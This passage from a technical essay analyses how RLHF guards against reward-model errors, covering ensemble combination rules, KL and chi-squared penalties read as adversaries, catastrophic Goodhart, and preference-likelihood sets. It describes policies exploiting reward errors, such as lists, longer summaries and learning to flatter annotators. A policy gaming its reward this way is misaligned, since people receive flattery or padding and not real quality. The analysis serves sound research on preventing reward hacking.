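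Now suppose that a single adversary must choose its weights for the whole policy. If the planner takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise, three models put the return at 0.8 + 0.6p and the dissenting model puts it at 0.8 − p. The penalised worst case is

0.8 − log( 0.75 · exp(−0.6p) + 0.25 · exp(p) )

This is highest when exp(1.6p) = 1.8, which makes p about 0.37. The worst case is then 0.84, compared with 0.8 for always taking action 2.

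The planner takes this risk because the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence is fixed. For small p, the benefit of action 1's higher average grows in proportion to p, while the loss from the adversary's reweighting grows in proportion to p², so the benefit exceeds the loss when p is small enough.

A fixed radius removes that reason to hedge. The adversary uses the full radius however small p is, so the worst-case value is linear in p, between 0.8 and 0.67, and the planner always takes action 2. Hedging helps only if the models disagree about more than one action. Suppose they scored action 2 at −0.2, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.4, with a different model giving the low score than for action 1. At a KL radius of 0.1, either action alone guarantees 0.67. An even split returns 0.6 under each of the two models that give a low score and 1.4 under each of the others, and guarantees 0.82. With a separate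 adversary for each action, the split would still guarantee only 0.67, because the adversaries could put extra weight on one model for action 1 and on a different one for action 2.

Separate adversaries are at least as pessimistic as a single adversary with the same λ or ρ. They are too pessimistic if one of the candidates is the intended reward. But reward models usually make errors on different responses, and then it is reasonable to rely on different models for different responses.

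Separate adversaries are also more convenient, because the adjusted scores can go straight into PPO or, in a many-step problem, into an ordinary Bellman recursion. A single adversary couples all the states, as the shared Wasserstein budget does, so the recursion no longer applies, but a gradient method still works. At each step, the method estimates the policy's average return under each of the K models, computes the tilted weights, and improves the policy against the weighted average of the models.

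### Ensemble rules as special cases

People who train reward-model ensembles usually combine the scores with a simple rule: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three come from the penalised KL formula. Expanding it in powers of 1/λ gives

μ − σ²/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) − …

where μ, σ² and κ₃ are the mean, variance and third central moment of the scores. A very large λ leaves only the mean, and a λ close to zero gives the minimum. Stopping after the variance gives the variance-penalised rule, which is exact if the scores are normally distributed.

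The table compares the exact formula with the variance rule for action 1.

| λ | Exact | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | −1.40 |

At λ = 0.1 the variance rule gives a score far below that of any of the four models. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble can justify such a score.

The variance rule also penalizes high and low outliers equally. The scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 2.2 have the same mean and variance as action 1's scores, so the rule gives both sets 0.76 at λ = 1. The exact formula gives 0.82 for these scores, whose outlier is high, and 0.71 for action 1's, whose outlier is low. Since action 2 is at 0.8, the exact formula would choose an action with the first set of scores over action 2, but would choose action 2 over action 1.

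Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default, because a few models can't give a good estimate of anything beyond the variance. Even the variance is hard to estimate with so few. If the true variance is 0.48, the 71% error they give for a five-member estimate puts action 1's score anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.93, a range that includes action 2's score.

The exact formula is also inaccurate with small samples, and it tends to give scores that are too high. If one retrained model in twenty would give a response a low score, a five-member ensemble has a 77% chance of containing no such model, in which case neither rule can lower the score by much.

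Hahami and colleagues' choice of λ is harder to defend. In RLHF, the coefficient β already sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. They acknowledge that β and λ serve different purposes, but set them equal for simplicity. They then present the resulting penalty, σ²/(2β), as a principled default that needs no tuning. But a designer who lowers β from 1 to 0.1, so that the model can move further from the reference policy, also cuts action 1's exact score from 0.71 to −0.06. More caution may well be appropriate further from the reference policy, but the derivation doesn't show that it should increase at this rate.

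The derivation doesn't establish that the planner should be cautious, either. The same paper starts from a Bayesian view of RLHF, in which exp(r/β) is proportional to the probability that a response is optimal, and arrives at

β log E[exp(r/β)]

This formula raises an action's score when its reward is more uncertain. At β = 1, it gives action 1 a score of 1.18, compared with 0.71 from the worst-case formula. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking, which is a good reason but doesn't follow from the mathematics. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test either version.

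All these rules need comparable scores, but the constant that preference data leave undetermined can differ between models and between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and median are meaningless if each model has a different constant. A model whose scores all happen to be 5 lower would always supply the minimum, however it ranked the responses. They fix this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

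The choice of rule made little difference in their experiments. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on a summarisation task.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared six rules for combining five judges' scores to pick the best of 32 answers from a small language model on school-level maths problems. No rule reliably beat the plain mean. But the test had only 120 problems, and the model rarely solved them, so the chosen answer was correct only about 10% of the time. The results are compatible with the cautious rules being up to 4 percentage points better, which would be a large improvement on 10%.

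### A normal posterior and the Mahalanobis ball

For expected return, a KL ball around a normal distribution with mean r̄ and covariance Σ is equivalent to a Mahalanobis Wasserstein ball, as the penalised formula shows.

The return x · r is then normal, with mean x · r̄ and variance V = xᵀΣx, so the penalised KL worst case is exactly x · r̄ − V/(2λ). For a ball of radius ρ, the planner needs

max over λ > 0 of { x · r̄ − V/(2λ) − λρ }

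Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = √(V/(2ρ)). At that value the two penalties are equal and add up to √(2ρV), so the worst case is

x · r̄ − √(2ρ) · √(xᵀΣx)

This equals the Wasserstein worst case that Ruan and colleagues derived, with √(xᵀΣx) as the dual norm and δ = √(2ρ). KL radii of 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to Wasserstein radii of 0.45 and 1, respectively.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested a rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean. For normally distributed scores, this gives the worst-case mean within a KL ball of radius 0.5 around each response's reward distribution. Fixing λ instead of the radius gives the variance rule. Doubling the standard deviation of the scores doubles the penalty under a fixed radius but quadruples it under a fixed λ.

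Chi-squared balls have a similar link to the Mahalanobis norm, even when the centre isn't normal. If Σ is the covariance of the ensemble members' rewards, a chi-squared ball of radius ρ has the same worst case as a Mahalanobis ball of radius √ρ, as long as ρ is small enough that the adversary's weights stay non-negative. At larger radii, the Mahalanobis ball, unlike the chi-squared ball, includes rewards outside the range of the members' rewards.

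The KL and Wasserstein balls match only for expected return, because they contain different distributions. The Wasserstein ball includes distributions that put a small point mass on a disastrous reward vector of the adversary's choosing, while the KL ball contains only distributions with a density.

The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes results showing that a KL ball, like the Wasserstein ball of Ruan and colleagues, turns a guarantee about a quantile into the same guarantee at a stricter risk level. But that stricter level can differ greatly between the two balls. With a normal centre and a 5% target, a Wasserstein radius of 0.05 requires planning for the worst 0.1% of draws. The KL radius that matches it for expected return is 0.00125, which requires planning for only the worst 4%. The KL adversary has to raise the probability of poor returns that the centre already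 allows for, because it can't push returns down past the target.

### Errors that every member shares

An f-divergence ball can't account for an error that all its hypotheses share. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error can't even be detected from the scores alone. If every judge overrates some responses by an amount h, the scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if the responses really were better by h. So no rule for combining the scores and no measure of disagreement can distinguish the two cases.

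They also measure how much independent information an ensemble contains. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation c, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)c)

independent judges would. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. By this formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

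Optimisation makes shared errors worse because it favours responses that the whole ensemble overrates. For best-of-n sampling, Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have thin tails, the ensemble overrates the chosen response by an average of at most √(2 log n) standard deviations of its mean error, not counting any constant bias on the prompt. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises this limit from 2.1 standard deviations to 3.7.

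To make their ensembles diverse, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs scored different responses highest among 16 candidates more than half the time.

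This diversity helped on summarisation. With the largest reward models, best-of-n sampling against a single reward model produced a better summary than the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining raised it to 90%.

Yet the members shared several flaws. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against the pretraining ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, the ensemble rewarded these features because all its members did.

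Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as answers that a program can check. An outside judge is less reliable, since noise in the judge's scores looks just like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with unrelated errors can separate the noise from the shared error, but in practice this needs a lot of data. They tested it on 80 pairs of maths answers and estimate that a useful result would have needed about 100,000.

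If the designer already suspects a particular shared error, an easier remedy is to add a hypothesis that corrects for it. For length bias, one could take the average reward model, remove the part of its score that length predicts, and include the result with a weight of 1%. A KL ball of radius 0.1 would then let the adversary raise that weight to about 8%. Whether this changes the plan depends on how much lower the new hypothesis scores the planned action than the other models do. At 8%, a gap of 11 units for action 1 lowers its score by about 0.9, but a gap of 0.5 lowers it by only 0.04. For a modest bias that affects many responses, the designer must either give the hypothesis much more weight or use a ball around the feature weights.

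## The reward errors covered by a penalty on leaving a reference policy

Most RLHF systems never compute a worst case, but they do apply a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before this training. This penalty has exactly the same effect as an adversary that changes rewards within a fixed set. The set contains large errors on responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but only small errors on responses that it gives often.

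### How the penalty acts as an adversary

In a one-step problem with reference policy π₀, the planner maximises

π · r̂ − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀)

The weight on the penalty is 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. (Hahami and colleagues use β for the weight itself.) This is the notation of Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, who find the adversary through convex conjugacy, which rewrites a convex function as a maximum of linear ones. For the KL penalty, it gives

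(1/β) · KL(π‖π₀) = max over Δr of { π · Δr − (1/β) · (Σ π₀(a) · exp(βΔr(a)) − 1) }

To check this, set the derivative with respect to each Δr(a) to zero. The maximum is at

Δr(a) = (1/β) · log(π(a)/π₀(a))

At that point the sum equals 1, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the second term is zero and the first is the KL penalty.

Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum, so the planner's objective equals

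min over Δr of { π · (r̂ − Δr) + (1/β) · (Σ π₀(a) · exp(βΔr(a)) − 1) }

The adversary lowers each reward by Δr(a) and pays the second term as a charge. Its best choice makes the charge exactly zero, and no choice with a zero or negative charge can lower the return further. We can therefore replace the charge with a limit:

min over Δr of π · (r̂ − Δr), subject to Σ π₀(a) · exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1

The limit doesn't depend on π, so this is an ordinary max-min problem with a fixed ambiguity set. Derman and colleagues found a policy-dependent set for the same penalty, in which the reward for an action a can fall by at most (1/β) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)). This bound is negative when the policy takes an action less often than the reference policy does, so that action's reward has to rise and the set excludes r̂.

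The same duality holds for many regularisers other than KL. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that maximising any concave function of the occupancy measure is equivalent to planning against an adversary that is penalised for changing the reward. The function determines the penalty.

### The running example

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(βr̂(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 2, this gives:

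| Action | Estimated reward | Probability | Adversary's change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | −0.236 | 0.764 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.036 | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.11 | +0.564 | 0.764 |

The policy's estimated return is 0.842 and its penalty is 0.078, which leaves the guaranteed 0.764.

The adversary raises action 3's reward because this makes room under the limit for cuts to the rewards of actions 1 and 2. The raise gives the planner an extra 0.06, since the policy takes action 3 only 11% of the time, while the cuts take away 0.14.

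All three actions end up equally valuable because neither side can then gain by changing its choice. If action 1 were still worth more than the others, the planner would take it more often, and the adversary would respond by cutting its reward further. The planner is indifferent between the actions only against this particular reward, so its choice of policy still matters. If it always took action 1, the adversary could lower that action's reward by almost 0.55, and the guarantee would drop to 0.45. Choosing uniformly would guarantee 0.67.

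Indifference also weakens one of Husain and colleagues' results. They prove that the policy learned with a penalty is optimal under the adversary's reward, and they find this striking. In the running example, every policy is optimal when all actions are worth 0.764. The same thing happens in many-step problems with a KL penalty, where their worst-case reward is

V(s) − γ · (the expected V of the next state)

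Each next-state term cancels against the following step's V, so every policy earns V of the starting state.

In a many-step problem, the penalty usually compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. The limit then applies to each state separately, as with a rectangular Wasserstein set, and a Bellman recursion still works:

v(s) = (1/β) · log Σ π₀(a|s) · exp(β · q(s, a))

A KL penalty on the occupancy measure would instead give one limit for all states. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the separate limits for each state with a gridworld where reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and stepping in water gives −1. In the state to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water.

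### The shape of the set

The estimate r̂ lies on the boundary of this set, not at its centre, because the sum is exactly 1 when Δr is zero everywhere. Rewards can rise without limit, but the average of Δr under the reference policy can't be positive, so the set excludes any error that lowers every reward.

Suppose the true reward of action 1 is 0.6, as in some earlier examples. The reward (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) is outside the set at β = 2, because the set allows action 1's reward to fall by 0.4 only if another action's reward rises. If the rewards of actions 2 and 3 rise equally, each must rise by at least 0.47, to about 1.27 and 0.67.

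However much the other rewards rise, no action's reward can fall by more than

(1/β) · log(1/π₀(a))

For an action with a reference probability of 1/3, the maximum fall at β = 2 is 0.55. For a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, it is 6.9. A fall of 11, as when action 1 is the lava, requires a reference probability below about one in 3.6 billion. Allowing larger falls for rarer responses is sensible if annotators compared responses from the reference policy, since the estimate is then best supported on common responses. But the set excludes rewards under which a common response is much worse than estimated.

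The penalty's strength also affects the shape of the set. As β grows, the set shrinks towards one in which no reward can fall below its estimate. As β approaches zero, the set grows to include every reward function whose average under the reference policy is at least as high as the estimate's.

A norm ball around r̂, by contrast, lets the reward rise as far as it can fall. A large ℓ1 or ℓ2 ball pulls the planner towards choosing uniformly, whereas a strong KL penalty pulls a language model back towards its reference model. With the KL penalty, the planner also still uses the sizes of the estimates. At β = 2, action 1's lead of 0.2 makes it 1.5 times as likely as action 2, whereas an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.5 makes the two equally likely.

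If the intended reward is outside the set, the planner can still have a weaker guarantee. For any error Δr, the policy's true return is at least its penalised value minus

(1/β) · log Σ π₀(a) · exp(βΔr(a))

This shortfall is the same for every policy. For the reward (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), it is 0.17, so the guarantee falls from 0.76 to 0.59, below the 0.63 that the policy actually earns.

The shortfall can be used to compare errors. If the estimate is 0.1 too high on responses that make up half of the reference policy's output, the shortfall at β = 2 is about 0.05. The shortfall is the same whether that half consists of three responses or three million, although the ℓ1 size of the error is a million times larger in the second case.

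If the errors are normally distributed across the reference policy's output, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the shortfall is βσ²/2. The guarantee holds for every β, so we can choose the β that minimises the sum of the penalty and the shortfall. That minimum is σ√(2 · KL(π‖π₀)). The possible overestimate for such errors therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues used this square root to measure distance in their work on over-optimisation.

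### The dispute over entropy

Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. With n actions, this bonus differs from a KL penalty towards the uniform policy only by a constant, (1/β) · log n, so both lead to the same policy. Researchers have nevertheless reached opposite conclusions about what the bonus protects against.

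Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that entropy bonuses also correspond to an adversary. In the notation above, their limit is

Σ exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1

Because the sum leaves out the reference probabilities, it equals the number of actions when Δr is zero everywhere, so the set doesn't contain the reward used in training. In the running example at β = 2, the adversary's worst reward makes every action worth 1.31, which is more than the highest estimate. The guarantee of 1.31 holds only because the set is restricted to rewards higher than the estimates.

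Strengthening the entropy bonus makes this problem worse. If the adversary changes all three rewards equally, it has to raise them by at least 0.55 at β = 2 and by at least 2.2 at β = 0.5, where the bonus is stronger. Brekelmans and colleagues report that an appendix to the earlier paper therefore concludes that a stronger bonus can make a policy less robust to reward changes.

Putting the uniform reference policy back into the limit lowers every reward in the set by (1/β) · log n. The set then contains the training reward and grows as the penalty gets stronger. This description is better, but it doesn't change what any policy earns under any reward. The guarantee also falls as the set grows, from 0.76 at β = 2 to 0.69 at β = 0.5. Calling the policy at β = 0.5 "more robust" means only that its guarantee covers more rewards.

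Eysenbach and Levine also tested their claim on four simulated control tasks. Ordinary and entropy-based methods both earned high rewards in training, but only the entropy-based method did well under the worst-case reward. That reward is r − log π, and its average under the policy π is the average training reward plus the entropy bonus, so the test scored both methods on an objective that only the entropy-based method maximised. It doesn't show that the method protects against other reward errors.

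### Heavy-tailed errors

The shortfall involves an average of exp(βΔr), so heavy-tailed errors cause the same problem as in a KL ball around a posterior. If the probability of very large errors under the reference policy falls more slowly than any exponential, the shortfall is infinite no matter how strong the penalty is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can exploit errors in the estimated reward with almost no KL penalty if that reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Some policy then has an average estimated reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like. It behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but occasionally gives a response with an extremely high estimated reward.

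Suppose a response from the reference policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises this probability to 1/t can raise the average score by about 1 or more. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.013 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000. If the reference probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, the KL divergence would stay close to 1.

If the extreme scores are errors and true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy is barely better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They don't expect training to always find these policies, since other policies also score highly. They also don't expect a fixed KL target to help, arguing informally that a policy with a fixed KL divergence can always raise its score by making its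 rare exploits more extreme, and may sacrifice ordinary quality to do so.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

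This is reassuring about those two models, but the samples are too small to reveal errors that occur once in a million responses. Light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors either, because a reward model could give a harmful response an ordinary score, and the whole error would then come from how bad the response really is. For the same reason, clipping the estimated reward prevents enormous scores but doesn't rule out disastrous responses. Clipping can also create errors, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading system, which must account for huge gains and losses.

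Light-tailed errors alone don't ensure that quality rises as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes average quality grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They suspect that dependence between error and quality caused the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

They give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the estimate is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre responses, when their errors are large and positive. The average quality of the responses selected this way approaches 1, not 0 as the paper says, because the better mediocre responses are more likely to get an extreme score. Either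 way, quality stops improving, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

### Chi-squared penalties

KL belongs to a family called the alpha-divergences, and Brekelmans and colleagues derive the adversary's set for all of them. At α = 2, the divergence is half the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

½ · (Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1)

As long as the errors aren't too spread out, the adversary's limit becomes

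(mean of Δr) + (β/2) · (variance of Δr) ≤ 0

with both the mean and the variance taken under the reference policy. When the errors are more spread out, the left-hand side overstates how much the adversary can take away, so the set is slightly larger than this formula suggests.

In the running example at β = 2, the policy is (0.56, 0.42, 0.02) and every action is worth 0.782 after the adversary's change. At β = 3, the policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0). Actions 1 and 2 are then worth 0.827, but action 3 is worth only 0.627, so the planner is indifferent only between the actions it takes. This never happens with a KL penalty, which keeps some probability on every action the reference policy takes. Brekelmans and colleagues also plot other members of the family. With a weak penalty, the set is wider than KL's at α = −1 and narrower at α = 3.

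At α = 2, a finite variance is enough to keep the shortfall finite, as with a chi-squared ball around a posterior. This rules out the low-KL exploit described by Kwa and colleagues when the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the policy that has a KL divergence of 0.013 has an α = 2 divergence of about 500.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for chi-squared penalties from the way reward models learn. Training on comparisons makes the squared error in reward differences small on average over the reference policy's responses. Huang and colleagues show that the average error under a new policy is then at most roughly

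√((1 + chi-squared divergence) × average squared error)

The chi-squared divergence therefore measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new policy.

The training method χPO changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, by treating (1/β) · log(π/π₀) as the reward for a response. χPO instead uses (1/β) · (π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)), which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the policy can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about exp(βR) under a KL penalty, but by at most about 1 + βR under the mixed penalty. At βR = 10, those factors are about 22,000 and 11.

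Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four actions and 100 comparisons. The reference policy takes a safe action worth 0.5 half the time, a worthless action 49% of the time, and each of two rare actions 0.5% of the time. One rare action is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare action appears in the comparisons, and the estimate may then confuse the two.

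Suppose this happens and β is 10. The KL planner takes the worthless rare action 60% of the time and earns 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.26. The planner with the mixed penalty takes the safe action 93% of the time and earns 0.47. The shortfall is 0.47 with the KL penalty and at most 0.05 with the mixed one.

A stronger KL penalty would largely fix this. At a β of about 4.6, the KL planner earns 0.42. The example therefore shows only that KL penalties are more sensitive to the choice of weight. Huang and colleagues rely on a more elaborate construction in their appendix for the claim that every weight fails.

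They also prove that χPO, with a suitable weight, does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the reference policy gives reasonably often. The gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. However, the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best weight depends on quantities the designer doesn't know. The proof also assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for the reward the planner should pursue. If annotators consistently prefer flattery, χPO will learn to flatter them, and will get better at it with more comparisons.

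## Measuring distance by predicted preferences or resulting behaviour

Numerical distance poorly predicts whether a reward error will change what the planner does. In the running example, the reward (10, 8, 2) is an ℓ1 distance of 18 from r̂, but it is r̂ multiplied by 10, so it has the same optimal policy. The reward (0.85, 0.95, 0.2) is only 0.3 away, but it makes action 2 the best choice. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and its negative can be arbitrarily close if both are small enough, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

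In many-step problems, potential shaping is another harmless difference between rewards. It gives each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and one state has a potential of 100, while the others have none. Entering that state adds 90 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 100, which discounting reduces to 90, so the two changes cancel. Individual rewards change by up to 100, but the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

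A designer can avoid these problems by comparing either the human choices that two rewards predict or the behaviour that they favour.

### A ball of predicted preferences

Let p̂ be the probability, according to r̂, that an annotator prefers action i to action j, and let p be the probability according to another reward r. The KL divergence between the two predictions is

p̂ · log(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) · log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))

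The distance from r̂ to r is the average of this quantity over the pairs in the comparison data. It is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

Action 1 leads action 2 by 0.2 in the estimate. Reversing that lead to a deficit of 0.2 produces a divergence of 0.02 nats per comparison of the two actions, and making them tie produces 0.005. For actions 1 and 3, where the lead is 0.8, the reversal produces 0.30 nats and the tie 0.074. The ball therefore needs a much smaller radius to include rewards that overturn the doubtful ranking than to include ones that overturn the clear ranking.

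When rewards are linear in features and r̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate from n comparisons, a reward at this distance ρ from r̂ has a log-likelihood exactly nρ below the maximum. The ball then contains the rewards that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep every reward whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum, which corresponds to a ball of radius ζ/n. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such a set also bounds the total variation distance between predicted preferences.

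The usual 95% cutoff for a single gap between two rewards is a total log-likelihood drop of 1.92 nats. If annotators' choices match r̂'s predictions, it takes about 390 comparisons to rule out a tie between actions 1 and 2, but only 26 to rule out a tie between actions 1 and 3.

Comparisons provide much less information about how bad a clearly inferior response is. If r̂ puts one response 6 below another, it predicts that annotators will reject it 99.75% of the time. Increasing the gap from 6 to 51 adds only 0.11 nats of divergence per comparison, about a third of what reversing actions 1 and 3 adds. If a response loses every comparison, the data put no lower limit on its reward, which is one reason the papers in this area assume bounded rewards.

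The ball also accounts for sampling error but not for annotator bias. Suppose action 2 is better than action 1 by 0.2, but annotators like something superficial about action 1 and choose it 55% of the time. The intended reward is then 0.02 nats from the estimate on that pair, however much data the designer collects. With ζ fixed at 2, the guarantee holds for fewer than about 100 comparisons only because the ball happens to be wide enough to include the intended reward. With more comparisons, the ball shrinks and no longer contains it.

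### How data coverage shapes the ball

For small errors Δ, the KL divergence on a pair is approximately

½ · p̂(1 − p̂) · (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)²

Averaging over the data gives a quadratic function of Δ, so the ball is approximately an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions that annotators have compared often and wide in the others. It is therefore a Mahalanobis ball whose matrix comes from the data rather than the designer's guesses.

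Suppose annotators have compared actions 2 and 3 400 times, but actions 1 and 2 only 25 times. With ζ = 2, the set allows action 1's lead over action 2 to be from about −0.6 to 1.0, and action 2's lead over action 3 to be from about 0.4 to 0.8.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* builds its pessimistic planner on this ellipsoid. Rewards are linear in features, with estimated weights θ̂, and the matrix Σ_D is the average of

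(φ(i) − φ(j)) (φ(i) − φ(j))ᵀ

over the compared pairs. The set contains the weights θ for which

√( (θ − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI) (θ − θ̂) ) ≤ f

The small term λI keeps the ellipsoid finite in directions with no data. The worst case has a closed form, as it does for any ellipsoid:

(φ̄(π) − v) · θ̂ − f · √( (φ̄(π) − v)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ (φ̄(π) − v) )

where φ̄(π) is the policy's average feature vector and v is a reference feature vector.

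The paper proves that, with high probability, this planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most a constant times √(d/n) times the square-root term above for the best policy, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. If the intended reward is in the set, the chosen policy's true score is at least its worst-case score, which is at least the best policy's worst-case score because the planner chose the policy with the highest one. The best policy's worst-case score is below its true score by at most twice its own penalty. The bound doesn't depend on uncertainty about other policies, so the data need to cover good behaviour but not everything else that a language model might write. The paper also proves that, among problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

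The constant is a serious problem because it grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. As the reward gap between two responses widens, the annotator's choice becomes more predictable, so we learn less from it about the size of the gap.

### Measuring the worst case against a baseline

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons, so a policy's absolute return has no lower limit in a preference ball. The planner therefore has to measure each policy's advantage over a baseline policy under the same reward, which cancels the constant.

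The reference vector v does this for linear rewards. *Principled Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparisons give no information about the first weight. The first action's penalty multiplier grows without limit as λ shrinks if v is zero, but is at most 1 if v is the second action's feature vector.

The choice of baseline can change which plan is selected. The table uses the comparison counts from above and the ellipsoid for ζ = 2.

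| Baseline | Best policy | Guaranteed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Action 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Action 3 | (0.07, 0.93, 0) | 0.40 |
| Mix of the compared responses | (0.06, 0.94, 0) | 0.19 |

Any baseline has a guaranteed advantage of 0 over itself, so the planner leaves it only when some other policy is better under every reward in the set. With 25 comparisons, the data can't establish which of actions 1 and 2 is better, so the planner keeps whichever one the designer chose as the baseline. A designer who chooses action 1 because it has the highest estimated reward gets no protection here.

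Zhan and colleagues recommend a baseline drawn from the responses in the comparison data, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common feature vector in that data. Both are sensible, since the data are most informative about differences from responses that annotators have seen often. In the table, this kind of baseline leads the planner to choose the well-tested action 2.

### Turning the adversary into a training loss

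With a neural network as the reward model, finding the worst reward in the likelihood set is hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest replacing the limit on likelihood with a charge for fitting the data badly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, turn this idea into a practical training method. In the notation of the previous section, with π₀ as the reference policy and π_b as the baseline, they solve

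max over π of min over r of { η · ( π · r − π_b · r − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀) ) + L(r) }

Here L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. The adversary may select any reward in the model class, but it incurs a penalty for each recorded choice that its reward predicts poorly. A larger η makes the adversary stronger.

Next they swap the order, so that the adversary moves first. For a fixed reward r, the best policy π multiplies each reference probability by exp(βr(a)) and divides by a total Z. Rearranging gives

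r(a) = (1/β) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + (1/β) · log Z

The planner's best penalised return is (1/β) · log Z. Subtracting the baseline's return cancels this term, because the baseline's return contains log Z too. Apart from a constant, what remains is a loss that involves only the policy:

L_DPO(π) − (η/β) · Σ π_b(a) · log π(a)

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses, in this case the baseline's. The designer doesn't have to train the adversary, because the second term takes its place. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), and in practice they train the model to imitate the responses that annotators preferred.

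In a small example with three responses, a, b and c, the only data point is a comparison in which a beat b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c. Training can therefore end with half the probability on c, which nobody has compared with anything and which is in fact worthless. The extra imitation term moves all the probability to a.

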